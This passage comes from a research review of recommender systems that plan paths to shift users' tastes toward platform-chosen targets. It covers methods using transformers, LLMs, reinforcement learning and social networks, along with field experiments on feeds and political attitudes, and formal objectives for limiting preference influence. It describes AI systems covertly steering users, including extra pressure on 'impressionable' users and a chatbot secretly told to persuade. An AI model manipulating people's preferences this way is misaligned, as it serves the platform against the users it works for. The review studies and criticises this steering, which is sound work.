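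The simplest way to find such a path is to draw a graph of films, join any two that someone watched in succession, and take the shortest route. But that route may include films Eric would refuse. Zhu and colleagues instead trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on slices of real viewing histories. They gave the network the last film of each slice in advance, so it learned what people tend to watch on the way to a given target film. It also learned an "impressionability" weight for each user, which controls how strongly the target influences the recommendations. The aim was to lead easily influenced users to the target in fewer, larger steps.

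The tests used film ratings from MovieLens and listening records from Last.fm, with a random target for each user. No real user saw the recommendations. The tests assumed that users accept every item, and a separate prediction model simulated their tastes. Within 20 steps, 25.9% of the film paths reached the target, compared with 7.3% for the best alternative. For music, the figures were 14.2% and 6.3%.

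A second measure, now standard in this field, is the increase of interest:

IoI = log P(target | history + path) − log P(target | history)

Here P is the stand-in model's estimate of the chance that the target comes next. The average IoI for films was 2.61, which corresponds to multiplying that chance by about 14.

This measure has a basic weakness because the stand-in model learned from people who mostly chose their own films. Someone who chooses *Titanic* probably liked romance already, so adding it to Eric's history raises the model's estimate of his interest in romance, even if watching it would leave his taste unchanged. The stand-in also predicted poorly, placing the film a user watched next in its top 20 only 26% of the time. For music, the figure was 5%.

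### Re-planning after each response

Real users skip things, so a path planned in advance soon goes out of date. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance*, choose one item at a time and update the user's vector after each response. The score of item i for user u with target j is

score = P(u accepts i) × (q_i − p_u) · q_j

The second factor, the guiding value, measures how far accepting the item would move the user's vector towards the target.

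Suppose the platform in the toy example wants Ana to like boxing. It can show her another video of any of the four kinds, and it treats the earlier scores as probabilities.

| Next video for Ana | Chance of watching | Guiding value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking | 0.91 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Gardening | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Football | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Boxing | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.12 |

Football has the highest score at first because Ana is twice as likely to watch it as boxing, and watching it moves the vector almost as far. If each video she watches moves the vector a fifth of the way towards that video, three football videos raise her chance of watching boxing from 0.19 to 0.46. Boxing then has the highest score, so the recommender shows it. If Ana skips a video, the vector does not change and the recommender chooses again.

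Bi and colleagues tested this on about 6,000 simulated users, who get bored with repetition and whose tastes move toward what they click. The table shows results after 20 recommendations, averaged over 50 random targets. Interest is the inner product of the user's true vector and the target's vector, both of length 1.

| Recommender | Share of items clicked | Change in interest in target |
|---|---|---|
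| Ordinary sequential model | 55.6% | −0.003 |
| Zhu and colleagues' network | 50.3% | +0.065 |
| Bonus for items similar to the target | 37.7% | +0.208 |
| Iterative preference guidance | 40.2% | +0.265 |

Unlike the Last.fm and MovieLens tests, this one measures the change in taste itself. But the simulator changes tastes by the same rule the method uses to calculate guiding value, which gives the method an advantage it might not have with real people. The method also reduced clicks by 28%. Bi and colleagues call the decline acceptable, though few platforms would accept it unless the target were very valuable to them.

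### Paths from language models and reinforcement learning

A language model can plan a path without training on any platform's data. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Influence Path Planning in Proactive Recommendation*, gave GPT-3.5 a user's age, sex, occupation, viewing history and target film. They asked it for at least five intermediate films, each strongly related to the next. One path went from *Frequency*, a thriller, through *Paths of Glory*, *Dr. Strangelove*, *Network*, *Being There* and *To Be or Not to Be* to Charlie Chaplin's *The Great Dictator*. The first two intermediate films share a director and a war theme, and the next two are dark satires of the media. The film dataset lists only titles and genres, so the model drew these connections from its general knowledge.

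Every path ended at the target because the instructions told the language model to end there. It is less clear whether users would accept the films on the way. Other language models, acting as users, mostly rated these paths as more acceptable than those of Zhu and colleagues' network. For music, however, a recommender trained on real listening records ranked the artists on the network's paths higher, at 1,255th for the user on average, compared with around 4,000th for those on the language model's paths. Language models may give higher ratings to paths that make sense as a story, even if people wouldn't play the artists on them.

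Wang and colleagues also asked three volunteers with experience in information retrieval to compare 100 pairs of paths. The volunteers preferred the language model's path in 67%, 64% and 84% of cases. They judged the paths without following them, so the test can't show whether following one would change anyone's taste.

The newest step is to train the path planner by reinforcement learning. *ProRL* (Hou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that is a weighted sum of the target's IoI, its rise in the user's ranking and the average predicted acceptance of the items on the path. The first two terms measure the user's shift toward the target, so the reward directly trains the planner to steer the user.

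Standard training failed at first, with the planner producing almost the same path for everyone within a few hundred updates, at the maximum length of ten items. Each extra item raised the reward on average, so the planner learned to extend the path before it learned which items to choose. Hou and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the average gain from each step's reward. If the average step adds 0.3, a step that adds 0.5 counts as +0.2 and one that adds 0.1 counts as −0.2, so a longer path brings no automatic benefit. After this change and a second one that made training less noisy, paths for films settled at about four items.

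Before reinforcement learning, the planner imitated real histories and reached an IoI of 0.86 on MovieLens. Afterwards it reached 2.85, and predicted acceptance fell only slightly, from 0.87 to 0.85. On data from the games shop Steam, IoI rose from 0.42 to 1.12, but predicted acceptance fell more, from 0.75 to 0.56.

Hou and colleagues then scored the paths with a different prediction model, to check that the planner hadn't just learned the quirks of the one used in training. The planner still had the highest IoI of the methods compared, and they conclude that the gains were not due to overfitting. The size of the gains is less reassuring, because on Steam the training model estimated that a path roughly tripled the chance of the user accepting the target, while the second model estimated an increase of about 22%.

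### Steering through friends

A platform can also leave the target user's feed alone and change what the user's friends see. Pan, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Recommendation in Social Networks*, propose showing the target item to selected contacts, in the hope that their enthusiasm spreads. Their system first estimates how each contact's exposure would affect the target user. It then adds or removes exposures one at a time, always making the change that most improves

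(target users' total chance of accepting the item) − γ × (loss to their contacts)

In this formula, γ is the weight on the contacts' loss, not a discount factor. The loss arises because the target item replaces an item that a contact would have rated higher.

The experiments used ratings and trust links from three review sites, but a formula generated the responses. With no limit on the loss to contacts, groups of 50 target users became more likely to accept the item, by a relative 5.9% on data from Ciao, 29.7% on Epinions and 27.9% on FilmTrust. On Ciao, the contacts' lists lost 79 rating points in total, or about 1.6 points per target user.

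The results depend heavily on how strong social influence is assumed to be and which users are targeted. In the main simulation, a single like-minded contact who rates an item 4 out of 5 can raise a user's chance of accepting it from 50% to over 99%. With influence a tenth as strong, the method still had a positive effect but did worse than a simpler one. The main results also include target users who would already rate the item as high as 4. When Pan and colleagues restricted the Ciao groups to users who would rate it 2 or lower, their method made acceptance less likely, partly because target users who disliked the item put one another off.

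### Choosing targets for fairness between items

Most of these studies choose their target items at random. *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (Xia, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier work rarely specifies how a platform should choose targets, and proposes fairness to less popular items as the criterion.

The system has two levels, both trained by reinforcement learning. Every few steps, the upper level picks a target, a point in the space of item vectors that need not match any real item. The lower level recommends real items near that point and is rewarded both for clicks or ratings and for moving the user's estimated taste closer to the target. The upper level's reward combines user feedback with a bonus of −log(popularity), where popularity is the share of users who liked the item. The bonus is 4.6 for an item liked by 1% of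 users and 0.7 for one liked by half.

In a simulator built from Kuaishou data, with sessions of up to 30 items, the system earned a total reward of 30.0, compared with 17.4 for the best competitor. About half of the difference came from longer sessions. But the simulated users leave whenever they see three items in a row from the most popular fifth, so any system that avoids popular items will keep them longer. Real users might do the opposite. Exposure also remained extremely unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.982, compared with 0.990 for the most equal competitor. Xia and colleagues measured reward, session length and exposure, but not whether users came to like obscure videos more.

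### The reasons for steering and the missing choice

Researchers justify this work by its benefit to users or by its commercial uses. Bi, Wang, Pan and their colleagues all present it as a remedy for recommenders that narrow people's interests by serving more of the same. For commercial uses, Zhu and colleagues mention promotional items, new arrivals and advertising, and Hou and colleagues imagine a streaming service that has just bought exclusive rights to a jazz catalogue.

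The experiments don't test the first reason, because they measure a user's interest in one target and not the breadth of the user's interests. The two can conflict under the update rule that Bi and colleagues use. The three football videos that raise Ana's chance of watching boxing to 0.46 also lower her chance of watching baking from 0.91 to 0.64. Her interests have shifted, but whether they have widened depends on how people's interests really change.

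The main objection is that the platform, rather than the user, chooses the target, which Hou and colleagues define as "platform-specified". If Ana asked for help learning to enjoy jazz, the same algorithm would be a kind of teacher.

People can discount an advertisement because it shows the product it is for, but each item on an influence path looks like an ordinary recommendation, and only the platform knows where the path leads. This difference matters even if, as defenders can argue, every shop window and advertisement tries to create new wants and an ordinary recommender also shifts tastes in directions nobody chose. The impressionability weight makes the problem worse because it puts the most pressure on the people least likely to resist. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that such strategies should serve the user's interests and meet ethical standards, but their reward has no term for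 either. A later section covers tests of consent and legitimacy.

### Why profit favours some targets

A profit-seeking platform would favour high-margin items as targets. Under the ranking rule, an item with a 25% higher margin can win a slot on immediate profit alone, even if users are up to 20% less likely to want it. The margin is higher when a sponsor pays, the licence is cheaper or the platform owns the item.

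A service gains more from steering a user's choices if the user's tastes change too. Suppose a music subscriber plays 600 songs a month, and each play of a song from an independent label costs the service a tenth of a cent less than a play of one from a major label. Moving 10% of the plays from major to independent labels for one month saves 6 cents. If the subscriber comes to prefer that music permanently, the saving recurs every month and is worth $6 in total at a monthly discount factor of 0.99.

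Bourreau and Gaudin (2022), in *Streaming platform and strategic recommendation bias*, analyse a streaming platform that charges users a flat subscription and pays royalties to two content providers. When one provider charges less, the platform biases its recommendations toward that provider. If users are not very sensitive to the bias, the platform can also credibly threaten to steer them away from a provider, which weakens that provider's position when royalties are set.

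Netflix licenses content for a fixed fee instead of a royalty for each view, so an extra view costs it nothing. *Dynamic Recommendation Bias* (Drugov and Jeon, 2026) shows that a platform that pays this way still has an incentive to bias its recommendations if it looks ahead. In the paper's model, a platform with its own shows negotiates a fee with an outside studio in each of two periods. The platform knows whether its own shows or the studio's suit users better. Users don't know this, but they learn from what the platform recommends.

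Two effects bias the first period's recommendations:

- If more users believe that the platform's own shows suit them, the platform would lose less by dropping the studio, so it can negotiate a lower fee.
- If more users believe that they match whichever content is better overall, they will pay more for the next subscription.

The first effect always favours the platform's own shows. The second favours the better content and carries more weight when the platform has more bargaining power, meaning it keeps a larger share of the gains from a deal. The table applies their formulas to three cases.

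| Users best suited to own shows | Platform's bargaining power | Users told to watch own shows |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 67% |
| 30% | 0.6 | 54% |
| 30% | 0.9 | 12% |

In the last case the bias favours the outside studio. The bias also makes both firms worse off overall, because users expect it and pay less for the first subscription. The platform would gain by promising honest recommendations, but users can't check whether it keeps the promise. In this model, tastes are fixed and recommendations change only what users believe about them. A platform that could shift the tastes themselves would have a similar reason to do so.

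The most detailed field evidence comes from *Playlisting Favorites* (2021), in which Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel examined how Spotify's curators ranked songs on its New Music Friday playlists in 2017. Among songs with the same rank, those from independent labels later got fewer streams, which suggests that the curators had ranked them higher than their appeal justified.

*Platform Power Struggle* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen, 2024) extended the work to 519,810 new songs and thousands of playlists. Between late 2017 and early 2020, the independent labels' share of promotion on new-music playlists rose from 38% to 55%. Spotify's own playlists promoted independent songs more heavily, relative to their later success, than the major labels' playlists did. Adding a song to playlists with another thousand followers raised its streams by 6.6 a day.

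These results fit the cost motive, since many people in the industry believe independent music is cheaper for Spotify, although the contracts are secret. But curators with no link to Spotify or the major labels favoured independent songs in the same way, and they don't pay Spotify's royalties. The comparison may partly reflect the major labels' preference for their own music. Some of the rise also has a more innocent cause, as Spotify doubled the number of places on these playlists and so discovered more independent songs that people liked.

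Listeners may not object to such steering. Aguiar and colleagues cite an experiment by the internet radio service Pandora, which played more or less of each major label's music without a significant negative reaction from its audience. Drugov and Jeon cite Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay's 2023 study of search rankings as evidence that Amazon favours its own products.

All of this evidence measures exposure and consumption. The extra 6.6 streams a day could come entirely from people who let a playlist keep playing, and the Spotify studies did not measure whether those listeners later looked for more independent music on their own.

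## What studies of real users show

The playlist studies don't establish whether listeners' tastes changed, which would require measuring the listeners themselves as well as what they stream. Recommendations clearly change what people consume while the recommendations are being shown. Evidence that tastes stay changed after the recommendations stop is much weaker, and none of the main experiments tests whether a long-horizon policy changes tastes more than a myopic one. Most of the large experiments measure political attitudes instead of tastes in music or films. Attitudes are not quite the same as tastes, since people can enjoy reading posts they disagree with, but they are the closest thing researchers have measured in thousands of people.

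### What people consume while the recommendations last

Zielnicki and colleagues estimated that showing a title on Netflix roughly triples the chance that an average user watches it. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of personalisation in a randomised experiment on about 900,000 Spotify users in 17 countries. One group got podcast recommendations matched to their music history, and the other got the most popular podcasts in their demographic group.

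Personalisation raised podcast streams by 29% but narrowed the range of podcasts that each person streamed. That range can narrow without a change in taste, for example if the app offers someone five podcasts about hip-hop instead of five on different subjects.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured viewing and attitudes separately. They built a YouTube-like site with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, participants watched a first video and then chose each next one from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. Some participants got a balanced list, with two videos from each side of the debate. Others got a slanted list, with three of the four videos taking the same side as the one they had just watched.

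Liberals and conservatives always began with a video from their own side. Among liberals, the slanted list raised the liberal share of chosen videos by 6 percentage points, and among conservatives it lowered that share by 12 points. Picking at random would have produced a difference of about 12 points, because the slanted list contained more videos from one side. So the supply of videos is enough to explain the change in viewing, without any change in what people wanted to watch.

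### Ratings and prices that follow the recommendation

A recommender can also influence how people judge an item. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on the predicted ratings that many sites display. In two of them, participants saw a predicted rating for a television programme and gave their own rating right after watching. Their ratings shifted towards the prediction, which acted as an anchor.

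*Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* reports a similar effect on willingness to pay, from three experiments on buying digital songs. Randomly assigned recommendations changed how much participants would pay for a song, even after the analysis accounted for their existing preferences.

Anchoring distorts the data a recommender learns from. Suppose the system predicts 4 stars for a programme that a viewer would otherwise rate 3, and the viewer gives it 3.5. The prediction then seems to be off by half a star when it was off by a full star, and retraining raises the system's estimate of the viewer's interest in similar programmes.

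A rating given minutes after a viewer sees a predicted rating is weak evidence of a lasting change in taste. The viewer might give a higher number without having enjoyed the programme more or wanting to watch another like it. To test for a lasting change, researchers would have to ask again weeks later, or observe what the viewer chooses when no predictions are shown.

### Attitudes after one session of videos

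Liu and colleagues surveyed participants' opinions roughly a week before the session and again immediately after it, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. The slanted list had a statistically significant effect on opinions in only two comparisons, both in one experiment on the minimum wage. Compared with the balanced list, it made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who began with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative.

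These weak results are informative because the experiments had an 80% chance of detecting effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04. They could also detect persuasion when it occurred. Among moderates shown slanted lists, those whose first video was conservative finished slightly more conservative than those whose first video was liberal. With balanced lists, the first video made no discernible difference.

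The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations become steadily more extreme and make viewers' opinions more extreme too. About 1,000 participants watched a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Increasing extremity had no detectable effect on opinions. Liu and colleagues also analysed YouTube's actual recommendations and found that extreme videos led to recommendations for slightly more moderate ones.

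The experiments are good evidence against the claim that recommendations quickly radicalise most viewers. They provide less evidence about slow change, because participants watched no more than five videos on subjects that Americans have argued about for years. A strong effect on a few people could also barely change the average. If 2% of viewers moved by 0.5, half the length of the scale, the average would move by only 0.01, too little for these experiments to detect.

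### Changing people's feeds for days, weeks and months

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to alter the feeds of X users for seven days in the summer of 2024. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. One experiment moved these posts far down the feed, and a second inserted extra ones at random positions. In all, 1,256 people completed the study.

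Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees. Ratings were 2.1 degrees higher than in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1) when participants saw fewer hostile posts, and 2.5 degrees lower (0.2 to 4.8) when they saw more. Both intervals come close to zero, but the opposite treatments produced opposite effects of similar size, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

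Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own algorithm. In 2023 they paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological feed, which shows the latest posts from accounts the user follows. They assigned the feeds at random, so some people who had been using the chronological feed switched to the algorithmic one, and others switched the other way.

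Switching the algorithm on made people's opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). That would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. For example, the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose from about 20% to 25%. Party identification and affective polarisation (how much more people like their own party than the other one) didn't change.

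The algorithm also showed more conservative posts (17.1% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 14.6% of the chronological one), so opinions moved in the same direction as the content. The experiment can't show whether this was steering, because the algorithm may have ranked those posts highly only because they got more engagement, and not for their effect on opinions.

Several large experiments have found no detectable effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This substantially changed the political content of the feeds and reduced use of the platforms, but attitudes did not detectably change. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources had the same result for attitudes.

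The longest experiment deliberately tried to change attitudes. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, altered the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of American users during the six months around the 2024 election. Their 9,386 participants included a control group and five groups that each had a different ranking method. One method promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones, and another added news from reliable sources. Four of the five methods aimed to reduce polarisation.

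Together, the five methods lowered affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, less than a quarter of the shift in opinions on X. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The methods had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for political violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The effect on polarisation was statistically significant at the 5% level, but polarisation was one of ten outcomes the researchers had planned to test. If none of ten independent outcomes had changed, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result. The similar finding by Piccardi and colleagues makes the effect more believable.

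These figures may understate what a platform could achieve. The browser extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Creators also had no reason to change what they posted, but they might if a platform adopted one of these methods for everyone.

### Whether the change outlasts the recommendations

A lasting change in taste should still be measurable once people go back to their ordinary recommendations, but few researchers have waited to check.

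| Experiment | Length of treatment | Last survey of attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | About 23 minutes | Immediately afterwards |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 7 days | The day after the study ended |
| Gauthier and colleagues | About 7 weeks | While people were still using the assigned feed |
| Stray and colleagues | Up to 6 months | While the new rankings were still running |

The week-long experiment by Piccardi and colleagues gives weak evidence that the effects of changing a feed fade afterwards. Reducing hostile posts raised warmth towards the other party by 3.2 degrees in surveys shown within the feed and by 2.1 degrees the day after the study, but these estimates are too uncertain to be sure that they differ. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while reading the altered feed, but no significant difference afterwards. The later survey asked how often they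 had felt these emotions over the past week, on a five-point scale, so it may have been less sensitive.

Gauthier and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the effects last. Switching on X's algorithm shifted opinions by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching it off for people who already used it changed opinions by only 0.02, and the margin of error rules out a reversal as large as 0.12. If the algorithm's influence ended as soon as people stopped using it, switching it off should have undone the shift.

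Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, which then remain in their feeds. Among people who switched the algorithm on and shared their account names, 11.7% followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They calculated that the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher in the first group's chronological feeds. People who switched the algorithm off did not follow noticeably fewer conservative accounts than those who kept it on.

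If this explanation is right, the effect lasts partly because an edge remains in the graph. The user still follows the activist's account, so the new content keeps appearing in the feed, and the opinions might fade if that link were removed. Following an account is also a choice, and someone who makes it probably wants more posts of that kind. The experiment therefore gives some evidence of a change in taste, but it can't separate that change from the effect of continued exposure.

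The comparison is also between two different groups of people, because no one in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. Those who began on the chronological feed had chosen it and tended to be slightly older and better educated. The difference between switching on and switching off remained after adjusting for such characteristics, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits such as personality could explain some of it.

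The recommender's record of a user could also prolong an effect. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Hosseinmardi and others that tested this on YouTube with automated accounts, which began with an extremist viewing history and then switched to moderate videos. The recommendations soon became moderate too. Automated accounts have no tastes, so the study isolates the recommender's part in the loop, and on YouTube the influence of past viewing on recommendations seems to fade quickly.

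One of the few measurements of how such effects fade comes from a study of a chatbot rather than a recommender system. In a pilot described in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers secretly instructed an AI chatbot to argue that social media benefits mental health whenever the topic came up. A comparison group got a balanced account, and the two groups totaled 4,423 people. While the instruction was active, the persuasive chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and after nine weeks it was 0.03, no longer statistically significant.

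If changes in taste faded at a similar rate, a recommender would have less to gain from causing them. Suppose a shift in taste brings in 1 point of extra reward a day. At a daily discount factor of 0.99, the shift is worth 100 points if it is permanent but only 29 if it halves every four weeks. At a discount factor of 0.8, roughly that of Meta's test, a permanent shift is worth 5 points and a fading one 4.6. Fading would therefore weaken the incentive most in systems with the longest horizons, unless they could easily renew the effect. The rate is only an illustration, because arguments from a chatbot may work very differently from months of music recommendations.

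### Why short experiments can miss slow change

How quickly an effect fades also determines how far a short experiment can be extrapolated. Suppose a recommender shifts an attitude by 0.01 standard deviations each week. The table shows the total shift if each week's change is permanent, and the total if each change halves every four weeks.

| | After 7 weeks | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 0.07 | 1.04 |
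| Halves every four weeks | 0.04 | 0.06 |

An experiment the size of Gauthier and colleagues' could not distinguish an effect of 0.07 from one of 0.04, even though after two years one recommender would have greatly changed people's attitudes and the other would have had almost no further effect. A single 23-minute session would miss both effects.

The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers on the X study works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which could explain why party identification didn't change in seven weeks. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) discusses a field experiment that encouraged people to follow new creators for four months around the 2024 US elections. Even four months may have been too short for participants to form strong connections with all of the creators, so the experiment probably underestimates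 the effect on long-term followers.

The six-month experiment gives some reason to doubt that effects build up steadily, because its effect on feelings towards the parties was no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues found after a week. Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured a stable end state, since users seem to take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. But the two experiments changed feeds in different ways, so the comparison is rough.

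Long experiments can lose many participants. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last, although the people who dropped out didn't differ measurably from those who stayed. Platforms can also change their algorithms during an experiment without telling anyone.

Comparing individuals can miss effects on the network as a whole. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate how a chronological feed would change the pattern of engagement across a network. In the model, people spread their attention more evenly over the accounts they already engaged with, and the debate becomes less segregated. This is compatible with the X experiment, which found no effect on polarisation, because the pattern of who engages with whom can change while each person's attitudes stay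 the same.

### Why records of behaviour are not enough

Platforms' years of records don't fully make up for short experiments, because exposure bias can make a change in what the recommender shows look like a change in taste. Suppose a recommender shows Ben 10 boxing videos in January and 40 in March, and he watches half of them each time. His boxing views rise from 5 to 20, although his taste hasn't changed.

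Dividing views by showings doesn't fully solve this. By March the recommender may have learned which boxing videos suit Ben, so that he watches 24 of the 40 instead of 20. His rate would rise from 50% to 60% because the videos match his taste better, even though his taste hasn't changed. A growing interest in boxing could also go unnoticed if Ben had already watched the best videos and the remaining ones were worse.

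People also look for content themselves. Liu and colleagues discuss a study of nearly 6 million YouTube commenters, which found that those who commented on moderately radical channels were more likely to comment on extreme ones later. Recommendations might have drawn them in, or they might already have been moving in that direction. Another study found that people often reach such videos through links on other websites, which YouTube's recommender doesn't control.

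A cleaner way to measure this would be to randomly assign two groups to different recommenders, then show everyone the same random selection of items for a while. Any remaining difference between the groups would have to come from the users themselves. The KuaiRand study showed users random videos in this way, but it did not compare groups that had previously used different recommenders.

### Long-horizon and myopic policies

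The theory predicts that a recommender trained on long-run reward will shift tastes more, or in more profitable directions, than one trained on immediate reward. None of these experiments tests that prediction. The political experiments compared an algorithm with a chronological feed or with a ranking that the researchers designed. The live tests at YouTube, Meta and Kuaishou measured engagement, conversions or revenue, but not taste.

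In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the degree to which undesirable and manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice "has yet to be measured". Since then, the experiments on X and the six-month experiment have measured how much particular rankings move political attitudes, but not how much of any shift is steering or how much a longer horizon would add.

The experiment by Stray and colleagues gives a rough idea of how hard it might be to steer users, because its designers picked most of the rankings for the change in attitudes they hoped to cause. Over months, the experiment moved the average person by less than a thirtieth of a standard deviation. A learning system might do better, because it could try many approaches on millions of people and keep whatever worked. But it would learn to change tastes only when doing so raised its reward, and it would have to detect effects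 this small in noisy data, so it might also do worse.

A direct test would need at least two groups of users with the same recommender, trained with γ = 0 for one group and with a long horizon for the other. After several months, the platform would show both groups the same random items for a week or two and compare what they chose. It could also survey users to check whether the way they described their interests had changed.

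The number of people required depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

n = 15.7 / d²

people, before any adjustment for their earlier answers. A difference of 0.12, like the one on X, needs about 1,100 people per group. A difference of 0.027 needs about 21,500, and one of 0.01 needs 157,000. The difference between two horizons could easily be at the small end, since both versions would often recommend the same items.

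Most academic teams cannot run surveys on that scale. Liu and colleagues recruited fewer than 3,000 people for each of their experiments, and even that was difficult. A large platform could assign millions of users to different conditions and compare their choices at little extra cost, since it already runs live tests of that size.

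## Ways to limit steering, and whose tastes should count

A large enough test could show that a long-horizon recommender had changed people's tastes, but not whether the change was good for them. That depends on which tastes should be used to judge the outcome, and anyone who proposes a way to limit steering has to choose them, explicitly or implicitly.

### A decision model in which the rewards change

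The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues on influenceable reward functions puts this question into a formal model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. The dynamic version has a family of them, R_θ(s, a, s′), with one for each state of mind θ that the user could be in. A state of mind includes beliefs and moods as well as tastes, and each action can change it along with everything else:

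(s_t, θ_t, a_t) → (s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1})

The same video can now have several ratings, and the designer has to decide which to add up. The graph model includes tastes in the recommender's state, which helps it predict clicks but doesn't determine which ratings should count.

Suppose a recommender shows Ana one video an evening for ten evenings. At first, she rates gardening videos 6 out of 10 and boxing videos 2. After three evenings of boxing videos, her tastes change, and she rates boxing 8 and gardening 3. If she tried both and thought it over, she would settle on 6 for gardening and 5 for boxing. The table compares two policies.

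| Taste used as the judge | Gardening every evening | Boxing every evening |
|---|---|---|
| Initial taste | 60 | 20 |
| Taste at the time | 60 | 62 |
| Final taste | 60 | 80 |
| Reflective taste | 60 | 50 |

Gardening scores higher under the initial and reflective tastes, and boxing scores higher under the other two. The final taste is an especially poor standard here because each policy scores higher than the other under the taste it leaves the user with. Under the changed taste, boxing scores 80 and gardening 30, while under the unchanged taste, gardening scores 60 and boxing 20. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best under every taste the user could reach.

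### Eight objectives and their flaws

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, several of which resemble methods already in use. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning score each recommendation by the user's taste at the time, because they add up clicks as they happen. Training a language model on people's ratings of its finished answers is closer to scoring by their final taste. Scoring by final taste gives a system the most freedom to influence people, since it can raise its score by changing their taste even when it acts only once.

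Judging recommendations by a user's initial taste can lock the user in, even though it looks safer. If a user already believes in conspiracies when training begins, the policy that scores best by that initial taste will keep showing conspiracy videos. If the user loses interest for some unrelated reason, the policy would steer them back toward the old belief. Asking the user again every few months may not help, because a user who is still locked in will ask for more of the same.

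Scoring a system's actions by the user's initial tastes can even favor actions that change those tastes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. He becomes a poet, hates it, and now rates each further day of encouragement at −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him because it still scores its actions by his initial taste.

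Two of the other objectives use the tastes a person would have developed without the system. One rates every outcome by those tastes, which is also the idea behind one of the safe-shift penalties tested in simulation. The other forbids any policy that makes tastes develop differently. In most of the paper's examples, only doing nothing satisfies that rule. Neither objective rewards the system for helping someone develop better tastes than they would have had anyway. A myopic objective avoids planned influence over later tastes but can still reward clickbait. The seventh objective uses a single trusted taste that somebody has to choose, such as the reflective one in the table.

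The last objective, ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing by every taste the user could come to have. It then rules out any policy if another accepted policy scores higher by at least one taste and no lower by any other. Suppose that, over ten evenings without the recommender, Ana would find mediocre gardening videos that score 5 an evening by her initial taste and 2 by her changed taste. Doing nothing then scores 50 by the first and 20 by the second. Ten evenings of good gardening videos score 60 and 30, so they pass. Replacing two of them with boxing also passes, at 52 and 40. Replacing three fails because the total by her initial taste drops to 48. In this example, the rule allows some boxing but not the three evenings that would change Ana's taste.

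With less convenient numbers, the rule allows no action. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that inaction always passes and that the rule would often prescribe it in practice. It's also unclear what inaction means for a feed, which has to show something.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are impractically cautious. They already assume that the designer knows every taste and how it changes, so better data wouldn't solve the problem. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people usually manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose wishes count.

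### Shortening the horizon

The simplest remedy is to shorten the horizon used in training. The two plans for Ana tie over nine evenings when scored by her taste at the time, and gardening wins when only eight evenings count. A recommender with γ = 0 would never start showing boxing. The change is easy to make, and OneRec-V2 already uses, in effect, a horizon of one video.

A recommender with a shorter planning horizon misses benefits that arrive late. In Keinan and Ben-Porat's example, a myopic recommender earned less than half of the possible likes. Carroll and colleagues find no horizon that is guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence, since shortening it can remove one incentive and introduce another, such as the incentive to show clickbait.

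It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, copying the most successful learners restored the longer-term incentive, and context swapping stopped working once the learners' audiences had diverged. Engineers can also bring that incentive back by choosing between myopic models based on long-run results. OneRec-V2's developers did something similar when they picked a reward partly for its correlation with return visits.

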